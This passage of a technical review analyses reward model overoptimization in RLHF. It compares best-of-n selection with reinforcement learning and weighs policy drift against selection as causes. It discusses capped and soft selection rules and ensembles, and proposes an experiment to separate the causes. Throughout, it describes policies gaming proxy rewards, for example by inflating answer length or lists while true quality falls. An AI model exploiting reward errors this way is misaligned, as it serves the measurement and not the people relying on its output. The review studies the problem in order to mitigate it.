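Gao et al. expect extremal Goodhart to account for most of β. Under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, β shrank as reward models grew, and they interpret this trend as a smooth improvement in robustness.

Their answer-length example, with invented numbers, illustrates how the two methods would differ. Suppose the lengths of the reference policy's answers are normally distributed, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50. Gold reward rises by one point per 100 words up to 400 words, then falls at the same rate. The proxy reward rises by one point per 100 words without limit. In a training set the size of theirs, with 180,000 responses, about six would be longer than 400 words, too few for the reward model to learn that gold reward falls beyond that length.

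| Source of the answers | KL divergence (nats) | Average length (words) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 200 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.9 | 362 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Best-of-60,000 | 10.0 | 413 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Policy trained to write 600 words on average | 32 | 600 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Policy trained to write 800 words on average | 72 | 800 | 8.0 | 0 |

The last two rows assume that training shifts the average length without changing the spread. The whole improvement is gone when the average reaches 600 words, and at 800 the policy is well below its starting quality. A developer who tested this reward model only with best-of-n would find almost nothing wrong with it. The reference policy writes a 600-word answer about once in 1.6 quadrillion tries, so no feasible n would reveal the problem.

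Drift therefore matters a great deal when the reward model has an error of this kind. But such an error can't explain the declines that experimenters measured under best-of-n, some of which began at a few hundred samples. Those declines must come from errors much closer to the reference policy's ordinary output.

### Why training reaches responses that sampling cannot

Best-of-n can make a response at most n times more likely, but the density ratio of a trained policy has no such limit. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens (words or pieces of words), so small changes compound. If training raises the probability of every token in a 100-token response by 10 percent, the response becomes about 14,000 times more likely.

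Training also works in steps, each starting from the policy the previous step produced. Suppose a developer runs best-of-4 on every prompt, trains the policy until it reproduces the selected responses exactly, and repeats. The best of four responses that are each the best of four is the best of 16. After ten rounds, the policy's output matches best-of-1,048,576, although the developer drew only 40 responses per prompt. After 24 rounds and 96 responses per prompt, the KL divergence is about 32 nats, and the policy in the length example writes nearly 600 words on average.

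This idealized training does nothing that best-of-n couldn't do with an enormous n, so the selection and drift explanations describe the same process there, but they differ over which part of the range causes the damage. Unlike the idealized version, a real network also generalizes. If it learns on some prompts that long answers score well, it will write longer answers to other prompts too.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the problem as a mismatch between two averages of the reward model's error. Ordinary training minimizes the average over reference responses. Optimization with a KL penalty tilts the reference policy exponentially toward high rewards, so the average that matters afterwards weights high-reward responses exponentially more. The first average can be very low while the second is high.

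### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

Gao and colleagues trained their policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. Gold reward took far more KL divergence both to rise and to fall than it did under best-of-n. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

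They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward. A small, well-aimed change can also shift both rewards while adding little KL.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so it needed more proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but it then peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n.

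This result fits poorly with a strong version of the drift explanation. If distance from the reference policy made the reward model fail, a trained policy should do worse than best-of-n at the same proxy reward, and the gap should widen as the policy moves away. The early gap matches that prediction, but the higher peak doesn't. The comparison covers one family of models and one set of training settings, and the plot cuts off the reinforcement learning curves at a proxy reward of 1.6, so it shows little about very heavy optimization.

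Gao and colleagues also found that gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the KL penalty. This was unexpected because developers add the penalty to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable, so a stronger penalty should yield more gold reward per nat. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, as stopping earlier would have done. At any given distance, it raised the proxy reward and left gold reward about the same, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

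PPO has a built-in penalty on moving away from a recent version of the policy, rather than the initial one. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that, for unknown reasons, this seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty on moving away from the initial policy.

### What fresh labels should do

If the reward model fails because the policy has left its training data, developers can collect new labels on the current policy's responses and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to predict the benefit. Suppose that a developer covers a total distance d in k rounds of equal length, with fresh labels before each round. They assume that α and β are the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. Each round then yields (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k rounds together yield

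d(α − β log d + β log k).

Over the same distance, k rounds gain β·d·log k more gold reward than a single round. At the distance where gold reward would peak in a single round, two rounds raise the improvement in gold reward by 69 percent and four rounds raise it by 139 percent. The α term does not change, so they conclude that fresh labels do nothing about regressional Goodhart. This assumes that α stays constant, but α would rise if fresh labels also made the reward model less noisy.

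The formula cannot hold for large k, because log k grows without limit while answer quality is bounded. If every round ran to its peak, k rounds would give k times the improvement of one round. Gao and colleagues expect the curve to stop holding when the distance per round falls below some minimum, and they did not test the assumptions.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds against a gold reward model. Overoptimization diminished each round as the reward models came closer to the gold standard, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimization always remained. The most robust variant started from the base policy, though this limited how far the policy could be optimized. If each round restarts from the base policy, distances do not add up across rounds, so the formula doesn't describe this variant.

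A gain from fresh labels is weaker evidence of drift than it seems, because selection without drift would produce one too. Suppose the reward model overrates a rare kind of response that the reference policy ordinarily produces. Optimization makes that kind common, so the next batch of labels contains many examples of it and the new reward model learns to score it lower. A fairer test would compare two batches of labels of equal size, one for the current policy's responses and one for new responses from the reference policy. If only the first batch helped, the gain would depend on which responses were labeled and not just on how many.

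### Reward models that agree until someone optimizes against them

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, gave early evidence that optimization exposes differences between reward models that ordinary validation misses. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 models of the largest size had nearly the same accuracy, averaging 71.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

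Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different best responses from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Models from other pretraining runs also gave the chosen responses significantly lower scores than the model that had picked them. The policy was frozen in this best-of-n experiment, so the disagreement does not depend on policy drift.

Every 2,000 steps during reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell as training continued, and it fell most when the KL penalty was weak and the two models came from different pretraining runs. Distribution shift may explain only part of this fall. If a trained policy's five summaries resemble one another, even accurate reward models will rank them less consistently, because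 the summaries differ less in quality.

Gold reward also seems to have fallen under reinforcement learning. When a larger T5 reward model judged the outputs, best-of-n improved quality up to the largest n tested, 32 for chat and 64 for summaries. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL, and the judge's scores eventually fell while the training objective still improved. The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the proxies, and scores from PaLM 2, a separate language model that had not seen those comparisons, showed more of this decline.

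Training changed the style of the policies' summaries. They roughly doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. This closely matches the answer-length example. Averaging five reward models did not prevent the increase, because all five extrapolated in the same direction.

Lists are a less clear case. About 8 percent of the chat responses in the preference data were lists, among preferred and rejected responses alike. After training, about half of the policy's answers were lists. A reward model trained on half of the dataset's 44,000 comparisons would have been trained on about 3,500 lists, so they were common in its training data. If the starting policy also wrote lists 8 percent of the time, a set of 32 candidates would include at least one about 93 percent of the time, so best-of-32 could have exploited the same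 preference for lists. Only the frequency of lists moved far outside the training data, and the reward model's error about a common kind of response was enough to cause that shift.

### Retraining for the current policy

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the most explicit theory of drift. Optimization needs the reward model with the lowest possible error on the current policy's responses, but standard training, even with unlimited data, converges to the one with the lowest possible error on the reference policy's responses. The policy gradient is therefore generally wrong after the first update.

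The argument assumes that no available setting of the reward model's weights reproduces human preferences exactly. If one did, it would have the lowest error on both distributions, and the same weights could be ideal for both. Larger reward models should come closer to reproducing those preferences, so drift could explain why Gao and colleagues measured a smaller β for them. Selection also explains this trend, because larger reward models make fewer errors on ordinary responses too.

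Ackermann and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a toy task in which the policy picks a point on a plane. The true reward has many peaks, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. The reward model ranked pairs of points from the initial policy accurately, but its accuracy on pairs from the current policy dropped quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. They then reweighted the original labels, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy was likely to produce, and retrained. Three such iterations brought the policy close to the best possible reward. Although they measured the loss of accuracy directly, the design guarantees a large effect because a network with four hidden units cannot fit a surface with many peaks.

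For language models, they tested summarization with a gold reward model. Averaged over three seeds, a policy with a billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.9 percent of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6 percent after three iterations of their method. They used the same labels throughout. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results instead, the win rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 percent.

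These numbers look like strong evidence for drift until one separates the method's parts. Besides retraining the reward model, it measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the initial one. In single-seed runs, changing only that penalty, with the original reward model still in place, produced most of the gain:

| Training method | Win rate over reference summaries |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
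| PPO with the penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two iterations | 68.6% |
| Full method, three iterations | 71.7% |

About two thirds of the 12-point gain came from letting the policy move further while it optimized the old reward model. The policy would have got worse if that model had already become useless at that distance. The ordinary PPO run seems to have been held back too tightly rather than allowed to move too far. Weakening the ordinary penalty also helped, though less than the full method.

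The reweighting was also very mild. Weights of this kind vary enormously, so the method compared the current policy with a blend of the old and new policies, then raised the resulting weights to the power 0.001. Under this formula, no pair's weight could exceed about 1.002, and a pair would have to become about 10^300 times less likely before its weight fell by half. Stronger weights did not clearly help. Without the blend, exponents of 0.001 and 0.01 both gave a win rate of 74.3 percent and 0.03 gave 72.2 percent, against 64.4 percent for PPO in the same comparison.

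The second reward model may therefore have helped mainly because its errors differed from the ones the policy had learned to exploit. Coste and colleagues found that proxies trained on identical data with different random seeds differ enough that averaging them raises gold reward. A control that retrained the reward model on unweighted labels would settle the question, but the ablations do not include one. Retraining after every 100,000 samples also beat retraining more often, which supports the same explanation. The authors suspect that PPO's value function needs time to adjust to each new reward model.

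*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports a similar benefit from a different technique, continually adapting the reward model to the latest policy's responses during PPO. This sped up training and raised the true reward.

Some mismatch between the reward model and the PPO setup exists before training changes the policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes PPO runs with 17 reward models and the same starting policy, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy's or trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Attributing every reward model failure to changes in the policy would mean counting these mismatches as drift.

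### More accurate judges, worse policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied reward models that compare two stories and write a verdict instead of scoring each one. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit users' votes on stories, and it labeled human-written stories to train smaller judges. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The policies then learned from the judges' choices between pairs of new stories that the policies had written.

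At every size tested, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on human-written stories more often than the verdict-only judges did. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained by a verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. The average advantage across all eight was 126 Elo points (Elo is a rating computed from wins and losses, as in chess), and the uncertainty interval for the difference excluded zero in five.

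One reasoning judge also produced a worse policy after its accuracy rose from 79.2 to 82.3 percent. In a separate comparison, a policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803 points and had dropped to 501 by step 460.

Larger policies also peaked earlier under a reasoning judge. An 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320, while smaller policies were still near their peaks at the end of training. Gao and colleagues saw no such effect of policy size, but they compared only two sizes, and their reward models gave scores instead of written verdicts.

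These results fit drift well, since accuracy on a fixed set of stories failed to predict how a judge performed once policies were trained against it. But they could have other causes. The two kinds of judge differ in training as well as in whether they reason. Both learned from human-written stories, so their training data differed from the policies' stories from the first step. The gold model gives verdicts without reasoning, and it may share preferences with the verdict-only judges. When a different, larger model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the verdict-only side in 42, which is hardly distinguishable from chance.

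Raychev and colleagues say their data do not identify drift as the cause. Moving further from the starting policy was not always harmful, either. In a separate series of runs with a verdict-only judge, the least restrained policy got the highest gold rating.

### What a frozen policy cannot test

Recent work often treats the drift explanation as settled. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) cites Gao and colleagues for the claim that reward models trained on fixed data suffer from overoptimization once the policy drifts away from those data, and its method keeps improving the reward model on the current policy's responses. Gao and colleagues were more cautious. They allowed that noise of another shape could be the cause, and they ran no experiment to separate the two explanations. Their β is also positive under best-of-n, where the policy never changes, so β cannot measure drift alone.

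Best-of-n shows that overoptimization doesn't require drift, but not that drift matters little in training. Their largest best-of-n experiment stopped at about 10 nats, and reaching 32 nats would take about 200 trillion samples per prompt. Trained policies can reach such distances, where an error like the one in the length example does all its harm. The two causes can also add up. A policy might first learn to exploit errors in the reference policy's ordinary output, then move on to responses for which the reward model has no evidence.

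A direct test would match a trained policy's responses with best-of-n winners that have the same proxy reward, then compare how often the reward model ranks pairs correctly in each group. Lower accuracy on the trained policy's responses would measure the effect of the policy change, while equal accuracy would mean that the change adds nothing beyond the effect of a high score.

Such a test requires reliable records of individual verdicts, which are easy to lose. Raychev and colleagues tried to reconstruct how often their judges agreed with the gold model on stories the policies wrote. They could match the stored verdicts only by training checkpoint and row order, not by prompt or story, so they did not treat the resulting percentages as evidence.

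## What changes to the selection rule reveal about the cause

With the policy frozen, an experimenter can still change the rule for picking the final response from the n candidates. If gold reward falls under one rule but not under another, the candidates can't be the whole cause, because they were the same under both rules.

Best-of-n and most of its proposed replacements select responses using only their proxy scores. For a given prompt, the curve of the reference policy's average gold reward at each proxy score is the same under all these rules, which differ only in how often they select each score. If the curve never turns down, no other rule in this group does better on average than best-of-n, because the candidate with the highest proxy score also has the highest expected gold reward. When a gentler rule beats best-of-n on the same candidates by more than sampling noise, the curve must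 turn down near the top for at least some prompts. This rules out proxy error that is independent of gold reward and has a log-concave density.

The comparison can't show why the curve turns down. A reward model may overrate a response because its training data contained only three similar responses, or because those data came from a different language model. The selection rule uses only the score, which is high in both cases, so telling the two causes apart requires other information about the response.

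### Rules that cap the selection

Sriraman and Block prove guarantees for perhaps the simplest alternative. Their rule draws n responses, ranks them by proxy score and returns one at random from the top n/c (rounded up), where c is a cap the developer sets in advance. When n is no larger than c, the top group contains one response, so the rule is ordinary best-of-n. As n grows further, the output approaches a random draw from the top 1/c of the reference policy's responses, and the probability of any outcome differs from that limit by at most 1/n. Drawing more responses then approximates the top 1/c more precisely without making the selection stricter.

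The guarantee requires only that the proxy rarely misranks pairs of ordinary responses. The reward-hacking term in the bound on win rate is c times the pairwise error, rather than n times as in best-of-n, so it no longer grows with n.

In the example with one trap in a thousand, a cap of 100 works well. Traps make up a tenth of the top 1 percent of scores, so the rule returns a trap 10 percent of the time. If traps are worth 0, gold reward settles at about 2.43 as n grows, above the best-of-n peak of 2.28. But with a cap of 1,000, the top 0.1 percent of scores are all traps, and gold reward falls to 0. Choosing c therefore requires the same knowledge as choosing n.

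The cap limits gold reward unnecessarily when the proxy's errors are harmless. In the normal-noise example, where gold reward and error each have a variance of 1, a cap of 100 keeps gold reward to about 1.88, while best-of-1,000 reaches 2.29 and is still improving.

Sriraman and Block motivate their rule by arguing that outputs the reference policy rarely produces are more prone to reward hacking. But the rule does not measure how unusual a response is. It limits the damage from overrated responses either way, so its success would not show whether they are unusual or common.

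Huang and colleagues impose a similar cap with a rule called Inference-Time Pessimism, which works as follows:

1. Draw n responses and score them with the proxy.
2. Find the threshold t at which the average of max(0, score − t) over the candidates equals s, a penalty strength that the developer sets.
3. Go through the candidates in order and accept each one with probability (score − t) / (highest possible score − t), or zero if it scores below t. Return the first one accepted.

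For example, if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and s is 0.005, the threshold is 0.9. The rule then ignores every response that scores below 0.9 and makes no response more than 20 times as likely, whatever the value of n. With enough samples, it approaches the policy that maximizes average proxy reward minus a penalty on the second moment of the density ratio. The worst-case bound multiplies the average squared error by this second moment, so the rule protects against any error whose average square is small.

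Huang and colleagues tested the rule on questions with checkable answers, using grade-school math problems from GSM8K, college-level math and chemistry questions from the MMLU benchmark, and 512 harder problems from the MATH benchmark. A small open language model wrote about 20,000 responses to each question, and the researchers repeatedly drew random subsets of size n from them. Four public reward models supplied the proxy scores. With the smallest, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters, GSM8K accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while under Inference-Time Pessimism it kept rising or leveled off.

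The table gives their GSM8K results at n = 8,192 for the smallest reward model and the largest, ArmoRM, which has about 8 billion parameters. Each entry is the relative change in accuracy compared with a single response from the reference policy.

| Reference policy | OpenAssistant, best-of-n | OpenAssistant, pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-n | ArmoRM, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
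| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

Best-of-n has the same KL bound, about 8 nats, in every row, but with the same policy it lowered accuracy under one reward model and raised it under another. Selecting the policy's highest-scoring outputs is therefore not harmful in itself. With ArmoRM and Mistral-7B, best-of-n beat the cautious rule by ten points, so even the few highest-scoring of the 8,192 candidates were worth picking.

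In the OpenAssistant results, accuracy under best-of-n ended below that of a single draw for all four policies, by more than twice the reported uncertainty. Independent error can't cause such a drop, whatever its distribution, so the reward model must have systematically favored some kinds of wrong answer. This fits Kwa and colleagues' inference that overoptimization comes from dependence between error and quality rather than from heavy tails.

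The accuracy results are much weaker evidence about training mismatch. All four reward models were off the shelf, so none had trained on these policies' answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that best-of-n keeps improving where a policy's responses are more "in-distribution" for the reward model, and they cite how well its scores separate right answers from wrong ones. But good separation is evidence that a reward model is accurate, not direct evidence of what its training data contained. If accuracy is the test of being in-distribution, every failure counts as distribution shift by definition.

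The comparison also favors the cautious rule because Huang and colleagues report results at its best penalty strength for each setting but fix n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They found that the two rules perform similarly once n is tuned too. Sriraman and Block interpret the same results as showing that tuned best-of-n mostly did better or needed fewer samples. The theory predicts that the rules perform about equally when answers are simply right or wrong. On 128 open-ended questions, where the cautious rule might gain more, the results were too noisy to show which rule was better.

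### Tuning the strength of selection

Soft best-of-n favors high-scoring candidates without always picking the top one, and the strength of this preference is adjustable. At zero strength it picks at random, and at very large values it reproduces best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm finds the best strength. It converts proxy scores to quantiles, takes gold scores for a calibration sample, and solves for the strength at which a slight increase would leave expected gold reward unchanged.

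Soft best-of-n is at its best setting when the quantile and the gold reward of the picked response have zero covariance within a set of candidates, on average. For best-of-n, a small increase in n moves probability from responses below the quantile e^(−1/n) to responses above it. At n = 100 this quantile is 0.990, so the best n is 100 if responses in the top 1 percent are no better, on a suitably weighted average, than the lower-ranked responses that best-of-100 also returns. The tuned setting in effect measures how far up the ranking the proxy still tracks quality. Tuning requires gold scores, so the method can't replace them.

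They first tested it on an error they had built in. A language model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and the proxy matched the true reward except among the highest scores, where they reversed the relation. Even when the reversal covered only the top 5 percent, tuned soft best-of-n gained about 10 percent over plain best-of-n from n = 50 onward. At n = 50, the chance that at least one candidate comes from the top 5 percent is already 92 percent.

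Khalaf and colleagues' second test usefully supplements the experiments with matched training data. It uses the pool that Coste and colleagues released, which has 12,600 responses from one policy to each of 1,000 prompts. Khalaf and colleagues drew pairs of responses from this pool, labeled them with a gold reward model, and trained very small proxies (44 million parameters) on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs. They made one version of each dataset with correct labels and one with 25 percent of the labels wrong, and trained on each version with four random seeds. They then applied the selection rules to 800 prompts, choosing from all 12,600 responses to each.

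The training pairs and the candidates came from the same policy. Khalaf and colleagues don't say whether the 800 prompts overlapped with the training prompts, but both sets came from the same 1,000 prompts.

Gold reward still rose and then fell in some runs, even with correct labels, and this pattern was stronger with wrong labels and with less training data. In other runs, gold reward declined from the first extra candidate. In still others, it fell or stayed flat over small and medium n and then rose at large n, an effect called reward grokking. The policy, the candidate pool and the gold scores were the same every time, so the shape of the curve depended only on the proxy. This is direct evidence that errors in the reward model can make gold reward fall without any shift in the candidates.

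In cases where gold reward fell under best-of-n, soft best-of-n with a tuned strength reached the same peak and then stayed almost flat. Some of that stability comes from the tuning, which uses gold scores and can always reduce the selection to a random pick.

A soft rule without such tuning can fail in the same way as best-of-n. Hsu and colleagues ran soft best-of-n at fixed strengths, with public reward models and n up to 1,024. Like best-of-n, it eventually lost accuracy on math problems and gold reward on open-ended instructions. Inference-Time Pessimism leveled off early, sometimes well below what was achievable.

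Best-of-Tails chooses between soft best-of-n and Inference-Time Pessimism for each prompt. It rescales the highest √n scores to a range of 0 to 1 and uses them to estimate a tail index, κ, which describes how crowded the scores are near the maximum. The rule assumes that the share of responses within a distance u of the maximum score is u^(1/κ). When κ is small, high scores are rare, and the rule weights candidates nearly exponentially, as soft best-of-n does. When κ is large, many responses score near the maximum, and the weights become nearly linear, as in Inference-Time Pessimism.

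Hsu and colleagues say that they set the midpoint between the two regimes at the median of the estimates for 500 prompts, which was κ = 0.1. At that value, about one response in 1,000 scores in the upper half of the scale, compared with half of responses at κ = 1. The typical prompt in their test therefore had few high-scoring responses, and some prompts had many more.

Best-of-Tails generally reached higher accuracy than Inference-Time Pessimism, without the late decline of best-of-n. This is some evidence that the right amount of selection varies by prompt. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the decline, because κ describes the proxy's scores, not its errors. Finding that gold reward fell mainly on prompts with a high κ would link κ to the decline. Hsu and colleagues also warn that estimates of κ are noisy below about 50 samples and can be misled by score distributions with several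 peaks. A cluster of traps that score far above the ordinary responses produces such a distribution.

### Rules that distrust some scores more than others

Reward model ensembles were an early attempt to use more information than a single score. Coste and colleagues tried three ways of combining the scores that their five proxies gave to a response. They used the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance, which penalizes disagreement among the proxies.

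These rules help only with errors that the five proxies don't share. Suppose each proxy has its own trap responses, one in every thousand, which are worth 0 but which it scores at 6. The other four proxies score them correctly. Such a response averages 1.2 across the five proxies, and about one ordinary response in nine has a higher average, so it almost never wins among 100 candidates. Its lowest score is 0. If all five proxies share the same trap, its average and lowest scores are both 6 and their variance is zero, so none of the three rules can detect it.

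When 25 percent of the labels were wrong, selecting by the average score led to overoptimization, but the two conservative rules nearly eliminated it. If the five proxies had overrated the same responses by the same amount, the lowest score would have been as misleading as the average. So the proxies must have disagreed about the overrated responses. Because all five were trained on the same data, their disagreement means that the data did not settle how good those responses were.

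The policy that wrote the candidates had also written the training responses, so these were gaps within the training distribution. The experiment therefore favors thin coverage as the explanation over responses from outside that distribution. Ensembles work less well once training shifts the policy, because their members can all extrapolate in the same direction, as they did on summary length in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

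Disagreement between reward models can't be measured when there is only one, so Yu and colleagues use a separate measure of uncertainty. Their method, caution, reverses an idea from reinforcement learning in which an agent receives extra reward for exploring unfamiliar situations. In one version of that idea, random network distillation, a network learns to predict the outputs of another network whose weights are random and fixed. Its predictions are good on inputs like those it trained on and poor on unfamiliar ones, so a large prediction error indicates novelty. Caution trains a predictor of this kind on typical responses, lowers each candidate's proxy reward by an amount that depends on the prediction error, and selects the candidate with the highest adjusted reward.

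Yu and colleagues report that caution substantially reduces reward hacking across their experiments, and prove that it improves on best-of-n in a simplified linear setting. They describe the responses it guards against as out-of-distribution. Since the reference policy wrote every candidate, the term here means that a response looks unlike the typical ones the error model trained on, which can happen just because the policy writes it once in 500 tries.

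The label "out-of-distribution" could also refer to the reward model's training data. Their grade-school math experiment used an existing reward model, so by that standard even the typical answers may have been out-of-distribution. If the error model's typical responses come from the reference policy, its prediction error measures how unusual a response is for that policy, and is a poor measure of how far the response lies from the reward model's training data.

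The success of the novelty penalty suggests that the harmful errors fall mostly on unusual responses, because the penalty would achieve nothing if overrated responses looked just like ordinary ones. This fits extremal Goodhart. It also fits the selection explanation, since a frozen policy occasionally produces unusual responses. The result can't support drift as the cause, because the policy never changed.

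The inference about unusual responses needs a control, because a novelty penalty that sometimes overrides the proxy's first choice also weakens selection. The capped rules show that weaker selection can raise gold reward without any information about novelty. A fair comparison would test the novelty penalty against a random pick from the top 1/c of responses, with c set so that both rules return responses with the same average proxy reward. If the penalty still gave higher gold reward, novelty would be helping to identify the proxy's errors. If the two tied, any gain from the penalty would come from weaker selection.

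### An experiment that would separate the causes

If a selection rule uses only the proxy score, the response it returns is a random draw from the reference policy's responses with that score. All such rules, including best-of-n, soft best-of-n and an exact exponential tilt, therefore share the same curve of average gold reward against proxy score for a given prompt. A policy trained with reinforcement learning may not follow this curve, because training could favor worse or better responses among those with the same score. The difference between the trained policy's gold reward and the curve, at the same prompt and score, therefore measures the effect of training beyond selection by score.

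An experiment could use this fact in four steps:

1. Train the proxy on the reference policy's own responses, and test on familiar prompts as well as new ones. Use a gold standard with checkable answers, or a gold model from a different family than the proxy.
2. Run best-of-n, an exponential tilt and reinforcement learning against this proxy, with n, the strength of the tilt and the amount of training chosen so that all three reach the same average proxy reward.
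3. Compare gold reward among responses with nearly equal proxy scores. Best-of-n and the tilt must agree, which checks the experiment itself. A lower gold reward for the trained policy would be the harm due to drift.
4. Collect equal numbers of fresh labels on the outputs of each procedure and of the reference policy, train a new proxy with each batch, and run all the procedures again from the start.

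Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson as a practical approximation to the tilt. It draws a random number of candidates (one plus a Poisson-distributed number with mean μ) and returns the best. At the same average reward, its KL divergence is within about 0.007 nats of the ideal tilt's, and they suggest using it to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. But this result assumes that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which in practice means replacing them with their ranks. Best-of-Poisson also can't make any response more than μ + 1 times likelier, while a tilt of the raw scores has no such cap. Since reinforcement learning normally optimizes raw scores, soft best-of-n with many candidates would imitate it more closely.

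The fourth step matters because the third covers only scores that sampling can reach. The two explanations predict different effects from the fresh labels:

| Source of the fresh labels | If the harmful errors lie in the reference policy's own output | If they lie where only the trained policy goes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | Gold reward peaks later under every procedure | Little change for reinforcement learning |
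| Best-of-n winners | Gains for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning | Little change for reinforcement learning |
| Trained policy | Gains for both | Gains mainly for reinforcement learning |

The most informative experiment would be to label best-of-n winners, train a new proxy on those labels, and optimize a policy against it with reinforcement learning. If the policy improved about as much as it does with labels on its own responses, it had been exploiting proxy errors on responses the reference policy already writes. If only labels on its own responses helped, the harmful errors would be on responses the reference policy almost never writes. Both kinds of error may exist, in which case the fraction of the improvement that best-of-n labels achieve would estimate how much each contributes.

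Earlier studies have carried out parts of this design. Gao and colleagues compared average results for best-of-n and reinforcement learning at equal proxy reward, and Ackermann and colleagues retrained their reward model for the current policy, but neither study used fresh labels. Khalaf and colleagues ran three selection rules on one pool of candidates with matched proxies, which covers the frozen half.

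That pool would also supply many of the labels. Its 12,600 responses per prompt contain 12 separate batches of 1,000, whose winners form 6 separate pairs. Over 1,000 prompts, this gives 6,000 comparisons between best-of-1,000 winners, enough to add substantially to a small training set. At n = 60,000, the same number of comparisons would take 720 million responses. Trained policies can move much further than best-of-60,000 sampling does, and at those distances no frozen policy could provide responses for the comparison in the third step. The evidence would then have to come from the retrained proxies.
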